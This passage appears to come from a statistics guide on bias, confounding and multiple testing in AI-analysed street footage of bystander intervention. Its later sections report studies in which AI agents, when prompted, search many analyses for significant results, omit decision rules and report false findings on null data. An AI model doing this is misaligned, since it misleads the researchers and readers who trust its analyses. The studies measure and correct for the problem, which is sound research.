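Camera operators choose what to record, much as officers choose whom to stop, and this creates a similar problem for bystander research. Operators may notice mild quarrels on the busy streets they watch most closely, but only serious fights on quiet ones. Clips with small crowds would then show more violence. The three-city researchers found that bystanders were far more likely to step in once the people in a dispute became aggressive, so bystanders on quiet streets would seem more helpful than they are, which could hide a real benefit of larger crowds.

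### How far the missing cases could move the answer

Researchers who know how many incidents are missing can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values the true figure could take. Let *h* be the helping rate in the recorded incidents and *m* the share of incidents that are missing. The true rate is *h*(1 − *m*) if nobody helped in any missing incident, and *h*(1 − *m*) + *m* if somebody helped in all of them.

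The three-city study found that somebody helped in 90.9% of its clips. If the clips covered 90% of the conflicts that the claim is about, the true rate would lie between 82% and 92%. If they covered half, it could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Nobody knows the real coverage, but if it is at least 55%, somebody helps in most such conflicts even if nobody helped in any that the clips missed. The figure of nine in ten is more fragile, because the true rate could be as low as 82% even with 90% coverage.

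Bounds on comparisons are even wider, because the missing incidents could have gone well in one group and badly in the other. In the earlier table, operators recorded 54 of 100 incidents with large crowds and 30 of 100 with small ones. The bounds run from 48% to 94% for large crowds and from 24% to 94% for small ones. Large crowds could therefore be anywhere from 46 percentage points worse for victims to 70 points better. This range includes the true difference, which is zero, but is too wide to show which crowd size is better for victims.

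Narrower bounds require assumptions, which researchers should state so that readers can dispute them. For example, they might argue from the operators' instructions that the filter could at most double or halve the odds ratio. An observed odds ratio of 2 would then imply a true odds ratio between 1 and 4. Knox and colleagues derived narrower bounds of this kind for police records, which is why their results depend on ρ.

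It is better to measure how likely incidents are to be saved. A city could keep all the film from a random selection of cameras and hours, have people search it for quarrels, and check which quarrels the operators had saved. Researchers could then estimate all four recording chances and weight each saved clip by one divided by its chance. In the example, 48 clips divided by 0.6 gives the original 80 incidents, and 6 divided by 0.3 gives the original 20. Software could help search the film if people also checked a random sample of the footage it didn't flag. The method would still miss incidents on streets without cameras.

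### Why more of the same footage does not help

It is tempting to think that a filter matters less in a very large dataset. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, showed with an exact formula that it doesn't. For an average such as the share of incidents where somebody helped,

error = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

*r* is the correlation between being in the data and having the outcome, *f* is the share of all incidents that the data contain, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula does not include the number of clips. If a city runs the same cameras for ten years instead of one, it gets about ten times as many clips from ten times as many incidents, so *f* and the error stay the same.

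In the example with large crowds, *r* is 0.24, *f* is 0.54 and σ is 0.4, which gives the error of 9 percentage points that turned 80% into 89%. With 40 clips, the 95% interval would extend about 10 points either side of 89%, wide enough to include the true value of 80%. With 100,000 clips it would extend only 0.2 points either side and would exclude the true value.

Meng's own example was the 2016 American presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to take part in a large survey and state their preference, with a correlation of only about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of the electorate, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

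The same calculation applies to the invented study of 100,000 street clips. Suppose the clips come from a million incidents, and somebody helps in 80% of them. Suppose also that the clips include 10.75% of the incidents with help and 7% of those without. The correlation between help and being recorded is only 0.05, but 86% of the clips show help. A random sample of 44 incidents would typically give an estimate as close to the true 80%. More cameras could reduce the error by raising *f*, the share of incidents on film, but only if they did not also make the selection more lopsided.

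New York's random audits remain useful even though software can search far more recordings. A random audit of 225 low-level recordings can estimate the share of unreported stops to within about five percentage points. Auditors could not make that estimate from recordings chosen by a model, however many there were, unless they knew each recording's chance of selection.

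## Confounding between crowd size and helping

Even if the software codes every clip correctly and the archive contains every quarrel in the city, larger crowds could be associated with more help without causing it. The reason could be a confounder, which is a common cause of two things that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The claim that larger crowds lead to more help is represented by an arrow from crowd size to helping. Suppose one of the people in a quarrel is out with friends, who make the crowd bigger and are likely to help. The diagram then also needs arrows from friends to crowd size and from friends to helping. Because of the friends, larger crowds would go with more help in the footage even if crowd size had no effect on helping.

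### Friends, severity, alcohol, place and hour

Friends are probably the most serious confounder in the three-city study, because Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two original parties as a bystander. If eight friends go out together and two of them start to fight, the other six count as bystanders. In Copenhagen, people who knew someone in the conflict were far more likely to step in than strangers were.

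The three-city analysis adjusted only for country and the length of the conflict. It deliberately left out personal ties because its main aim was to find out how often anyone helps, and that descriptive figure needs no adjustment for confounders. Interpreting the relation between crowd size and helping as causal would require adjusting for them.

Severity is harder to adjust for. A fight with punches attracts onlookers and prompts people to step in, which makes severity a confounder. But onlookers may also egg the fighters on and make the violence worse. Severity is then a step on the path from crowd size to helping, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Coders would therefore need to record how violent the quarrel was before the crowd gathered.

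Alcohol could bias the result in either direction. Streets near bars are busy when people are drinking, and drinking might make bystanders bolder or slower to notice trouble. If it mostly makes them less helpful, it would hide some of the benefit of a larger crowd.

Place and hour affect crowd size, but also how many groups of friends are present, how much people drink and how many door staff are there to stop fights. A street of bars at one in the morning on a Saturday has more of all of these than a plaza at noon in the same city. Adjusting for country accounts for differences between Amsterdam and Cape Town, but not for differences within a city. Place and hour are easy to adjust for, since every camera has a location and a clock.

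### An example in which crowds have no effect

Suppose that somebody helps in 95% of incidents where friends are present and 70% of those where they aren't, whatever the size of the crowd. Friends are present at 80% of incidents with large crowds and 30% of those with small ones. With 1,000 incidents of each kind, the footage would show this:

| | Helped, friends present | Helped, no friends present | Helped, all incidents |
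|---|---|---|---|
| Large crowd | 760 of 800 (95%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Small crowd | 285 of 300 (95%) | 490 of 700 (70%) | 775 of 1,000 (77.5%) |

The odds of help in the table are 9 in large crowds and 3.44 in small ones, an odds ratio of about 2.6. The three-city study found an odds ratio of 1.10 for each additional bystander, which over ten additional bystanders is 1.10^10, also about 2.6. An association of that size could therefore arise without any effect of crowd size, although the table's numbers are invented and don't prove that friends produced the published result.

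Researchers who know which incidents involved friends can undo the confounding. They calculate the rate of help separately for incidents with and without friends, then average the two rates using the same mix for both crowd sizes:

*P*(help if the crowd were size *c*) = Σ *P*(help | *c*, *f*) × *P*(*f*)

Here *f* is whether friends are present, and the sum runs over both possibilities. Friends are present at 1,100 of the 2,000 incidents, or 55%. The adjusted rate is therefore 0.55 × 95% + 0.45 × 70% = 83.75% for both large and small crowds, so the adjustment removes the false difference between them.

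This works only if the footage shows who the friends are. Suppose the software recognises friends in 60% of the incidents where they are present and wrongly reports them in 10% of the others, at both crowd sizes. Adjusting for the software's label gives 89% for large crowds and 79.25% for small ones, so more than three-quarters of the false gap remains. The paper could still truthfully state that it adjusted for social ties. With 100,000 clips divided evenly between the crowd sizes, the margin of error on that gap would be only about half a percentage point, so the result would look certain.

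A validation sample could fix this if human coders can recognise friends reliably, perhaps with the help of police files, as in Copenhagen. If neither people nor software can identify friends from the film, the adjustment formula cannot be applied.

### When helping draws the crowd

Reverse causation differs from confounding in that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. For example, a bystander who pushes between two men creates a commotion that draws onlookers.

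Suppose that somebody helps in 80 of 100 incidents, regardless of how many people were there at the start. A large crowd then gathers in half of the incidents with help and in a fifth of those without. That makes 44 incidents with large crowds, of which 40 had help (91%), and 56 with small crowds, of which 40 had help (71%). The odds ratio for help in large crowds compared with small ones is 4, although the large crowds gathered after the help.

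In the three-city study, coders noted the total number of bystanders at each event, so the count could include people who arrived after the first intervention. A better method would be to count the people present at the start of each ten-second interval until someone helps, and record whether anyone steps in during that interval. Coding film this way takes people a long time, but a detector could do the counting quickly. This method would exclude onlookers attracted by the help, but a loud fight can both attract onlookers and prompt help, so the analysis would still have to adjust for how violent the fight had been up to that point.

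The length of the conflict is also hard to adjust for. One reason to adjust is that a long fight gives a crowd more time to gather and bystanders more time to act, but help can also cut a fight short. Suppose that large crowds tend to prolong quarrels and help tends to end them. A short quarrel in front of a large crowd was then probably short because somebody stepped in, whereas a short quarrel on an empty street may have ended on its own. Comparing quarrels of equal length would therefore make crowds look more helpful than they are. Overall, the adjustment could have raised or lowered the three-city estimate, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

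### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers who can't measure a confounder can still calculate how strong it would need to be. One tool for this is the E-value, which starts from the risk ratio (*RR*), the chance of the outcome in one group divided by the chance in the other. In the example with friends, 90% divided by 77.5% is 1.16, which gives

E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)) = 1.16 + √(1.16 × 0.16) ≈ 1.6

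A hidden confounder could explain the whole association if it were 1.6 times as common at incidents with large crowds and also made help 1.6 times as likely. If both links were weaker than that, it could explain only part of the association. But one link can be weaker if the other is stronger. In the example, friends are about 2.7 times as common in large crowds and make help only 1.36 times as likely, yet they explain the whole association.

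An E-value of 1.6 is not reassuring, because large crowds could easily be 1.6 times as likely as small ones to include friends of the people fighting. The lower end of the three-city interval was 1.03 per bystander. Over ten bystanders, starting from the same 77.5%, that gives a risk ratio of about 1.06 and an E-value of only 1.3. The E-value doesn't measure how likely such a confounder is to exist, and it assumes that the coding and the sample of incidents are sound.

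### How far adjustment missed in advertising trials

The best way to test adjustment is to try it where a randomised experiment has already measured the effect. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, did this with 15 advertising campaigns on Facebook. For each campaign, Facebook had randomly assigned users to a test group that could see the ads or a control group that could not. The researchers then set the control group aside and compared people in the test group who had seen the ads with those who hadn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do.

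People who see an ad differ from those who don't, partly because Facebook's system shows ads to users it predicts will respond. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, activity on Facebook and many other characteristics, using several statistical methods. The table shows, for four of the campaigns, the estimated percentage increase in purchases among people who saw the ads. The last column gives the range of estimates the methods produced with the fullest set of data.

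| Campaign | Randomised trial | No adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 217% | 49% to 94% |
| 4 | 73% | 316% | 37% to 100% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −14% to −12% |

In campaign 4, which had 25.5 million users, the best adjusted estimate was 74%, almost exactly right. But without the trial, an advertiser could not have known which method to believe, or that this campaign was one of those that were easy to estimate. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Gordon and colleagues calculated that, for some campaigns, a missing variable would have to explain more than all the recorded variables combined to remove the error.

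Better data and newer methods did not solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 trials and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. The median increase in purchases was 5% in the trials, 24% with the better of two adjustment methods and 64% with the other. They believe the problem is more with the data than with the models, because platforms don't normally keep the details of the auctions that decided who saw which ad.

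Advertising may be an unusually hard case. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) contrasts it with medicine, where a well-known comparison found little evidence that observational studies published after 1984 reported effects consistently larger than, or qualitatively different from, those in trials. No algorithm sends crowds to the quarrels where people seem likely to help, so confounding could be weaker in street footage than in Facebook advertising. But footage provides only a handful of facts about each bystander to adjust for, far fewer than the thousands available about each Facebook user.

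Discounting every observational estimate by a standard amount is risky. In Campaign 15, adjustment turned an overestimate into an underestimate. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* bases its conclusion on a much larger collection of field experiments, including 153,787 from 398 news outlets.

### Designs that could isolate the effect

The most direct solution is a field experiment. Researchers could stage a mild incident on a real street, such as an actor dropping a bag of shopping, and randomly choose how many other actors stand nearby. Friendship, alcohol and time of day would then balance out on average across crowd sizes. But the result might not apply to a serious assault.

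A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes the size of the crowd. Suppose that train delays raise the average number of bystanders at quarrels in a station from 8 to 14, and that the share of quarrels in which somebody helps rises from 80% to 83%. If delays affect helping only through the size of the crowd, each additional bystander raises that share by about half a percentage point. But delays may also make passengers irritable and change the kinds of quarrels that occur. The method replaces the assumption that there are no hidden confounders with the assumption that delays affect helping only through crowd size, which may or may not be easier to defend.

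Researchers could also compare the same place over time, for example by using footage from one camera at the same hour on different Tuesdays. This controls for the street's fixed features, such as its lighting, layout and bars. But the people there may still differ, with a group of students out celebrating one Tuesday and a crowd of commuters another.

Whichever data they use, researchers can first write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, known as a target trial, and then imitate it as closely as possible. For the claim about crowds, it might look like this:

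| Part of the trial | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligible incidents | City-centre quarrels between two people in which nobody has yet stepped in |
| Starting point | The first threatening gesture |
| Comparison | Twelve bystanders or four, where the extra eight are strangers to both parties |
| Outcome | A given bystander tries to calm things down within one minute |
| Facts to record before the start | Place, hour, friends present, signs of drinking, how heated the quarrel already is |

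Fixing the starting point keeps people who arrive later out of the crowd count, which removes the simplest form of reverse causation. To specify the target trial, researchers must also say who the extra eight people are. Adding eight strangers to a quarrel is a different change from adding eight friends, and an estimate "per bystander" from mixed crowds doesn't measure the effect of either. If the film doesn't show who is friends with whom, an imitation of the target trial will still have the same hidden confounder as any other analysis of that film.

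### How well AI agents handle causal questions

An agent analysing street footage would have to recognise that friends might confound the result, then decide whether the film contains enough information to adjust for them. Earlier language models were poor at recognising confounders. Huntington-Klein and Murray (*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, 2024) asked models about confounders in the Coronary Drug Project, a large heart-disease trial for which experts had published lists of them. Models were only slightly more likely to label a variable a confounder if the experts had, and changing the order of the multiple-choice options could change the answer.

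*CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, tested AI models on questions from published research. Four OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5-mini, identified the outcome variable at least 92% of the time but chose the right control variables only about half the time. These models are now old, and the strongest current models do much better on some causal tasks.

One of those tasks is recognising when the data can't answer a question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve agents stories with simulated data, and in some cases the data could not answer the question asked. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate based partly on how easily water soaks into their soil. This also affects erosion but isn't recorded in the data. It is a confounder, like friends in the bystander example, so the correct response is that the data can't identify the effect of irrigation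 on erosion.

On an exam modelled on real research questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on abstention, a measure that penalises both answering when the data cannot support an answer and abstaining when they can. The other eleven agents scored between 29% and 73%, mostly because they answered when they should have abstained. Many of them were almost perfect on the answerable questions. Each run contained only about 16 abstention questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but Astra also led on a harder exam, with 99% against 84% for the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.1.

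This is real progress, but the agents had important help that street footage doesn't provide. They learned from the stories which variables affected which, including the hidden ones, and every agent could reconstruct the causal diagram almost perfectly. With footage, an agent that knows exactly what to do about a hidden confounder still has to think of it or be told about it.

Agents do less well when they must decide what evidence to collect. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave them simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse, whose output had dropped. Each agent could run 15 experiments before recommending a fix and explaining the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed on both the fix and the explanation in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Astra's fix worked 61% of the time when confounding made a harmless variable look like the cause, but only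 6% of the time when two separate causes each explained part of the drop.

Agents that tried a working fix almost always then recommended it, so they mainly had trouble choosing what to test. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) similarly attributes 94% of the classifiable errors in its simpler setting to experimental design and few to the reasoning afterwards. An agent with an archive of old film can't run experiments, but it must still choose which comparison to make. Researchers should therefore draw the causal diagram themselves, or at least check the agent's diagram before the agent sees the results.

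### Causal wording and its readers

Philpot and colleagues warn that their design can't provide the most rigorous evidence of causality, but their next paragraph is less careful. It describes "more populated settings providing a greater likelihood that someone helps", which a reader could easily take as a causal claim about crowd size.

Social science articles often use causal language even when their data generally can't establish causes. Calvin Isch and four colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania examined 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which capture a single moment. The abstract of their August 2026 paper, available in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, reports that 46% used causal language in their titles or abstracts. The annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

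This finding was itself extracted by AI. According to Silicon Canals, a language model trained on labels from GPT-4o did the coding, and checks against experts suggested that the labels slightly understated the amount of causal language. But two of the researchers read a sample of articles from prestigious journals and found that only 68% were strictly cross-sectional, so some of the others may have had better grounds for their claims.

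Isch and colleagues also gave 1,105 American graduates one abstract each, in one of several versions, and asked most of them to summarise it. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same versions. The table shows how many summaries made a causal claim.

| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original plus a note that the design can't establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
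| Original plus the note and AI feedback on the problem | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten to describe only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |

Rewriting the sentence worked best for people, and the reduction from the note alone was not statistically significant. A disclaimer in the limitations section of a bystander study is therefore a weak safeguard if the abstract implies that crowds cause help. GPT-4.1 responded more to explicit warnings, but it drew causal claims from nine in ten abstracts that reported only associations. A follow-up with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that asking for plain language increased unhedged causal claims, while asking for caution reduced them to an average of 5%.

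The wording seems to have had less influence on what readers believed about the world. Readers of the different versions did not differ significantly in whether they thought changing one thing would change the other. People who stated their beliefs before reading an abstract changed them only slightly afterwards. The experiment is better evidence that causal wording misleads readers about what a study has established than that it changes their beliefs about the subject.

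## Searching many hypotheses and many analyses

Crowd size and helping can also vary together by chance, and the more comparisons an AI system makes, the more chance patterns it will find. The system might test many hypotheses, such as whether helping varies with crowd size, rainfall, street lighting or thousands of other things. It might also test a single hypothesis in many ways, for example by changing who counts as a bystander or which clips to leave out. Searching over hypotheses is easier to correct for, because researchers can usually count them.

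### Ten thousand candidate patterns

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real relation. About one in twenty of the patterns that are not real will therefore count as significant.

Suppose an agent tests 10,000 candidate patterns in street footage, and 100 of them are real. Suppose also that its tests have 80% power, meaning they detect 80% of the real patterns.

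| | Real patterns | Chance patterns | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Pass the threshold | 80 | 495 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 "discoveries", or 14%, are true. That share depends as much on the quality of the candidates as on the threshold. If half of the 10,000 had been real, 94% of the discoveries would be true. A p-value of 0.03 is much weaker evidence from a broad search through many hypotheses than from a test of one well-supported idea.

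The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005. It limits the chance of any false discovery to 5%, but it would find only about four of the 100 real patterns (assuming their effects are equally strong and the estimates are normally distributed).

False-discovery control is less strict. Researchers choose the share of false discoveries they will tolerate on average, say 10%. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, they rank the 10,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in place *k* with

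0.10 × *k*/10,000

They then accept every pattern up to the last one that falls within its limit. In the example, this would yield about 18 real patterns and two false ones. This method misses most of the real patterns because the agent tried so many poor candidates, though more footage would recover some of the missed patterns.

Both corrections require a full list of the tests. An agent that looks at a chart and drops an unpromising comparison has in effect run a test that nobody recorded. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) found that agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests without being asked. This did not make their results reliable, because the agents had used the data to decide which tests to count.

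Some of the search may also happen across separate studies. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of those that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. If 20 teams test the same false idea and only those with significant results publish, a reader may see only one study with a single test.

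### Holdout data

Researchers set holdout data aside before the search begins and use it once to test what the search found. In the example, testing on a holdout as large as the search data would confirm about 64 of the 80 real patterns and 25 of the 495 false ones, raising the share of true discoveries from 14% to 72%. Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% across these 575 tests would leave about 45 real patterns and four false ones.

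If every test is on record, it is better to pool the data and apply false-discovery control to all 10,000 tests. This would find about 73 real patterns and eight false ones. A holdout is most useful when nobody knows how many comparisons the agent made.

The holdout works only if its results do not feed back into the search. If the agent learns that a pattern failed, changes its definition of a large crowd and tries again, the holdout has become part of the data being searched. Twenty independent attempts at a threshold of 0.05 have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that repeated use of a dataset can lead to overfitting even if every step looks sound.

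Researchers must also keep related clips in the same part of the split. Suppose a street is crowded on the night of a football final, and stewards break up most of the quarrels. If researchers split that night's 60 clips at random, about 30 go into each part. The agent finds that larger crowds are associated with more help, and the holdout appears to confirm it, but both parts show the same stewards on the same night.

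Whole streets and whole nights should therefore go into one part or the other. Splitting by street alone is not enough, because the final fills other streets too. A stronger test would use footage shot in later months on streets the agent has never searched.

Clips from the same night also contain less information than their number suggests. If each of *K* groups contains *m* clips whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

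*K* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent clips. If the 100,000 clips in the invented study came from 200 nights with 500 clips each, and ρ were only 0.05, they would be worth about 3,900. A p-value that ignored this would be far too small.

Even a well-separated holdout tests only whether a pattern recurs. Confounding by friendship, for example, would produce the same misleading relation in both parts.

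### One hypothesis, many defensible analyses

An agent that tests only the claim about crowds must still make many decisions. It could include or exclude friends, count bystanders at the start or over the whole incident, and adjust for the length of the conflict or not. Six decisions with three options each allow 729 analyses. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths, and it can mislead people who don't intend to cheat.

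Human researchers have the same problem. Bertran and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not. Such projects used to take months or years to organise, but AI agents can now produce hundreds of analyses with little effort.

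In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They asked Agent A for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B for evidence of no correlation. Both agents had to make defensible choices, but they could vary the sample, the survey weights, the adjustments and how they constructed the outcome.

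Both agents succeeded. Agent A found that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). Agent B found a change of +0.0005 points for each additional 1 nanomole per litre (interval −0.0050 to +0.0060, p = 0.855).

These results conflict less than they seem to. Converted to Agent B's units, Agent A's estimate is −0.0045, which lies inside Agent B's interval. Agent B's estimate was less precise and could not rule out Agent A's effect, which is tiny on a scale from 0 to 27. The experiment demonstrates that an agent can meet a request for "no correlation" with an imprecise analysis, but one pair of results is not enough to estimate how often agents would succeed.

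### How far a prompt can steer the analysis

Bertran and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 4,946 analyses by agents built on two versions of Claude and two of Qwen. The agents worked on the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys about television news and political views. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate for each dataset, so agents could not disagree simply because they were estimating different things.

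They also gave each agent one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one as plausible. In the fourth, they asked the agent to find supporting analyses within conventional practice, and in the fifth, they openly encouraged it to search for a significant result. A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each analysis and rejected about a third of the analyses.

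Agents with the last persona declared the hypothesis supported far more often than agents told it was implausible. The gap ranged from 34 percentage points for television news to 66 for programming. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the most aggressive persona and 21% from the sceptical one, which narrowed the gap in conclusions without closing it.

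*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with people on a task from an earlier project, in which 73 teams used the same international surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Two agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5), each did the task 20 times. Claude Code averaged 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, against 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human ones, and most were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

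The researchers then repeated the task with a prompt telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support. This barely changed the average estimates. In a third version, they asked the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although about 70% of the estimates in an average run were still not significant. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%.

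Claude Code more often found support for the hypothesis by setting no standard than by loosening a stated one, which it seldom did. Twelve of its 20 plans under the third prompt gave no rule for deciding whether the hypothesis was supported, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. A reader who checked only the regressions would have missed the missing rule.

More worryingly, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that the beliefs assigned to agents can influence their estimates. They gave agents opposing views on four questions, including the one about immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

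| What the prompt contained | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about the answer | Bertran and colleagues | Modest shift in conclusions |
| A belief about the answer | Alizadeh and colleagues | No detectable shift in estimates or verdicts |
| A belief about the answer | Miao and colleagues | Opposing beliefs led to diverging, often opposite, results |
| A request for supporting results | Bertran and colleagues | Support 34 to 66 points higher than with a sceptical persona |
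| A request for supporting results | Alizadeh and colleagues | Support from 10% to 90% in Claude Code, 15% to 25% in Codex |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues used the one analysis each agent chose to report after fitting 100. In Miao and colleagues' study, the two sides' results were almost equal at first, diverged over ten rounds of searching, and diverged further when the agents chose which analysis to report. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger difference than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt.

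The null result from Alizadeh and colleagues is also imprecise. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two of 20 neutral runs and five of 20 runs with the stated belief. These counts are compatible with an effect anywhere from a small fall to a rise of nearly 40 percentage points.

The studies also differ on whether review would catch the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses by Miao and colleagues, and a majority of each three-person expert panel passed 31 of a sample of 40. But the reviewers worked from summaries and the experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a pass is limited evidence that an analysis was sound. The auditor used by Bertran and colleagues read complete records and rejected the aggressive searches much more often. Reviewers who want to detect a search should therefore ask for the agent's full record.

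Newer models still have this problem. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, compared with the 5% expected from a single, honestly reported test. The prompt encouraged the agents to search for a result, so these are not the error rates for ordinary requests, but a busy researcher could easily type something similar.

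### Measuring the search

Unlike a human researcher, an agent can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its p-value:

1. Keep the code for the analysis that the agent chose.
2. Run that code on many random subsamples of the data, and separate those with a p-value at least as small as the original from the rest.
3. Reset the agent and give it the same prompt with subsamples from both groups.
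4. Record how often it chooses the same analysis in each group.

The corrected value is

*p* × (chance of choosing the analysis when its result looks this good) / (overall chance of choosing it)

If the agent makes the same choice regardless of the results, the ratio is 1 and the p-value needs no adjustment. In one application, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. That ratio would raise a p-value of 0.03 to about 0.07.

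The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that the subsampled units are independent, so here too the data from each night would have to be kept together. It also doesn't account for a person reading the result and rewriting the prompt.

Miao and colleagues instead compare a result with the other results that defensible analyses could have produced. Their m-value is roughly the share of those analyses with a result at least as extreme. On the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses that passed AI review, for about $100. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, so a single significant result on this question means very little.

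A low m-value is a reason to examine an analysis more closely, but an unusual analysis may be the right one. If most agents ignored friendship and one found a way to adjust for it, its estimate might be both the most extreme and the best.

### Testing in sequence with POPPER

An agent can also use its speed to look for evidence against a claim. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built POPPER, named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. One agent proposes a test of something that should be true if the null hypothesis (that there is no relation) is true, and another runs the test. POPPER then rejects the null hypothesis if the evidence is strong enough, or tests again if it isn't.

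Repeating an ordinary test until the p-value falls below 0.05 would produce far too many false positives. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A large payout is evidence that the null hypothesis is false. The conversion is

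*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers fix in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of *p*, so a p-value of 1 gives 0.5 and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5.

POPPER combines tests by multiplying their e-values, which is like staking all the winnings from one bet on the next. If the first stake is £1 and every bet is fair given what has already happened, the average payout can't rise above £1, however many bets are made.

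POPPER rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the researchers will accept, so the threshold is 20 when α = 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, the product reaches 20 in at most 5% of cases. If it did so more often, a gambler who started with £1 and always stopped at £20 would average more than £1, which is impossible with fair bets. The limit holds whenever POPPER stops, so it can keep testing without raising the false-positive rate above α.

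In the paper's example, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of an immune protein, using α = 0.1 and therefore a threshold of 10.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that affect the gene's activity | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

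The paper gives no p-value for the third test, but its final product fits only if that test counted as a p-value of 1.

On shuffled data with no real relations, POPPER made false discoveries in 8% to 10% of cases across three collections of hypotheses, in line with its 10% target. It detected about 60% of real relations. The guarantee on false discoveries holds only if the p-values are valid and each test follows from the hypothesis. Without the component that checks relevance, false discoveries rose to 34% in one collection. With a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 78% in the same collection.

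The guarantee also applies to only one hypothesis at a time. Running POPPER on the 10,000 candidate patterns with α = 0.05 could still let through up to 495 false ones. Huang and colleagues leave false-discovery control across many hypotheses to future work.

A more basic limit is that POPPER currently tests hypotheses only against existing data. Its design allows for new experiments, but Fa and Culjak point out that nobody has yet used it to run them. They want agents to look for ways a claim could fail, including through new experiments. If friendship explained the whole relation between crowd size and helping, POPPER would still be right to reject the hypothesis of no relation. More tests on the same archive could raise the product further without showing that crowds cause people to help.

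### When the model already knows the famous result

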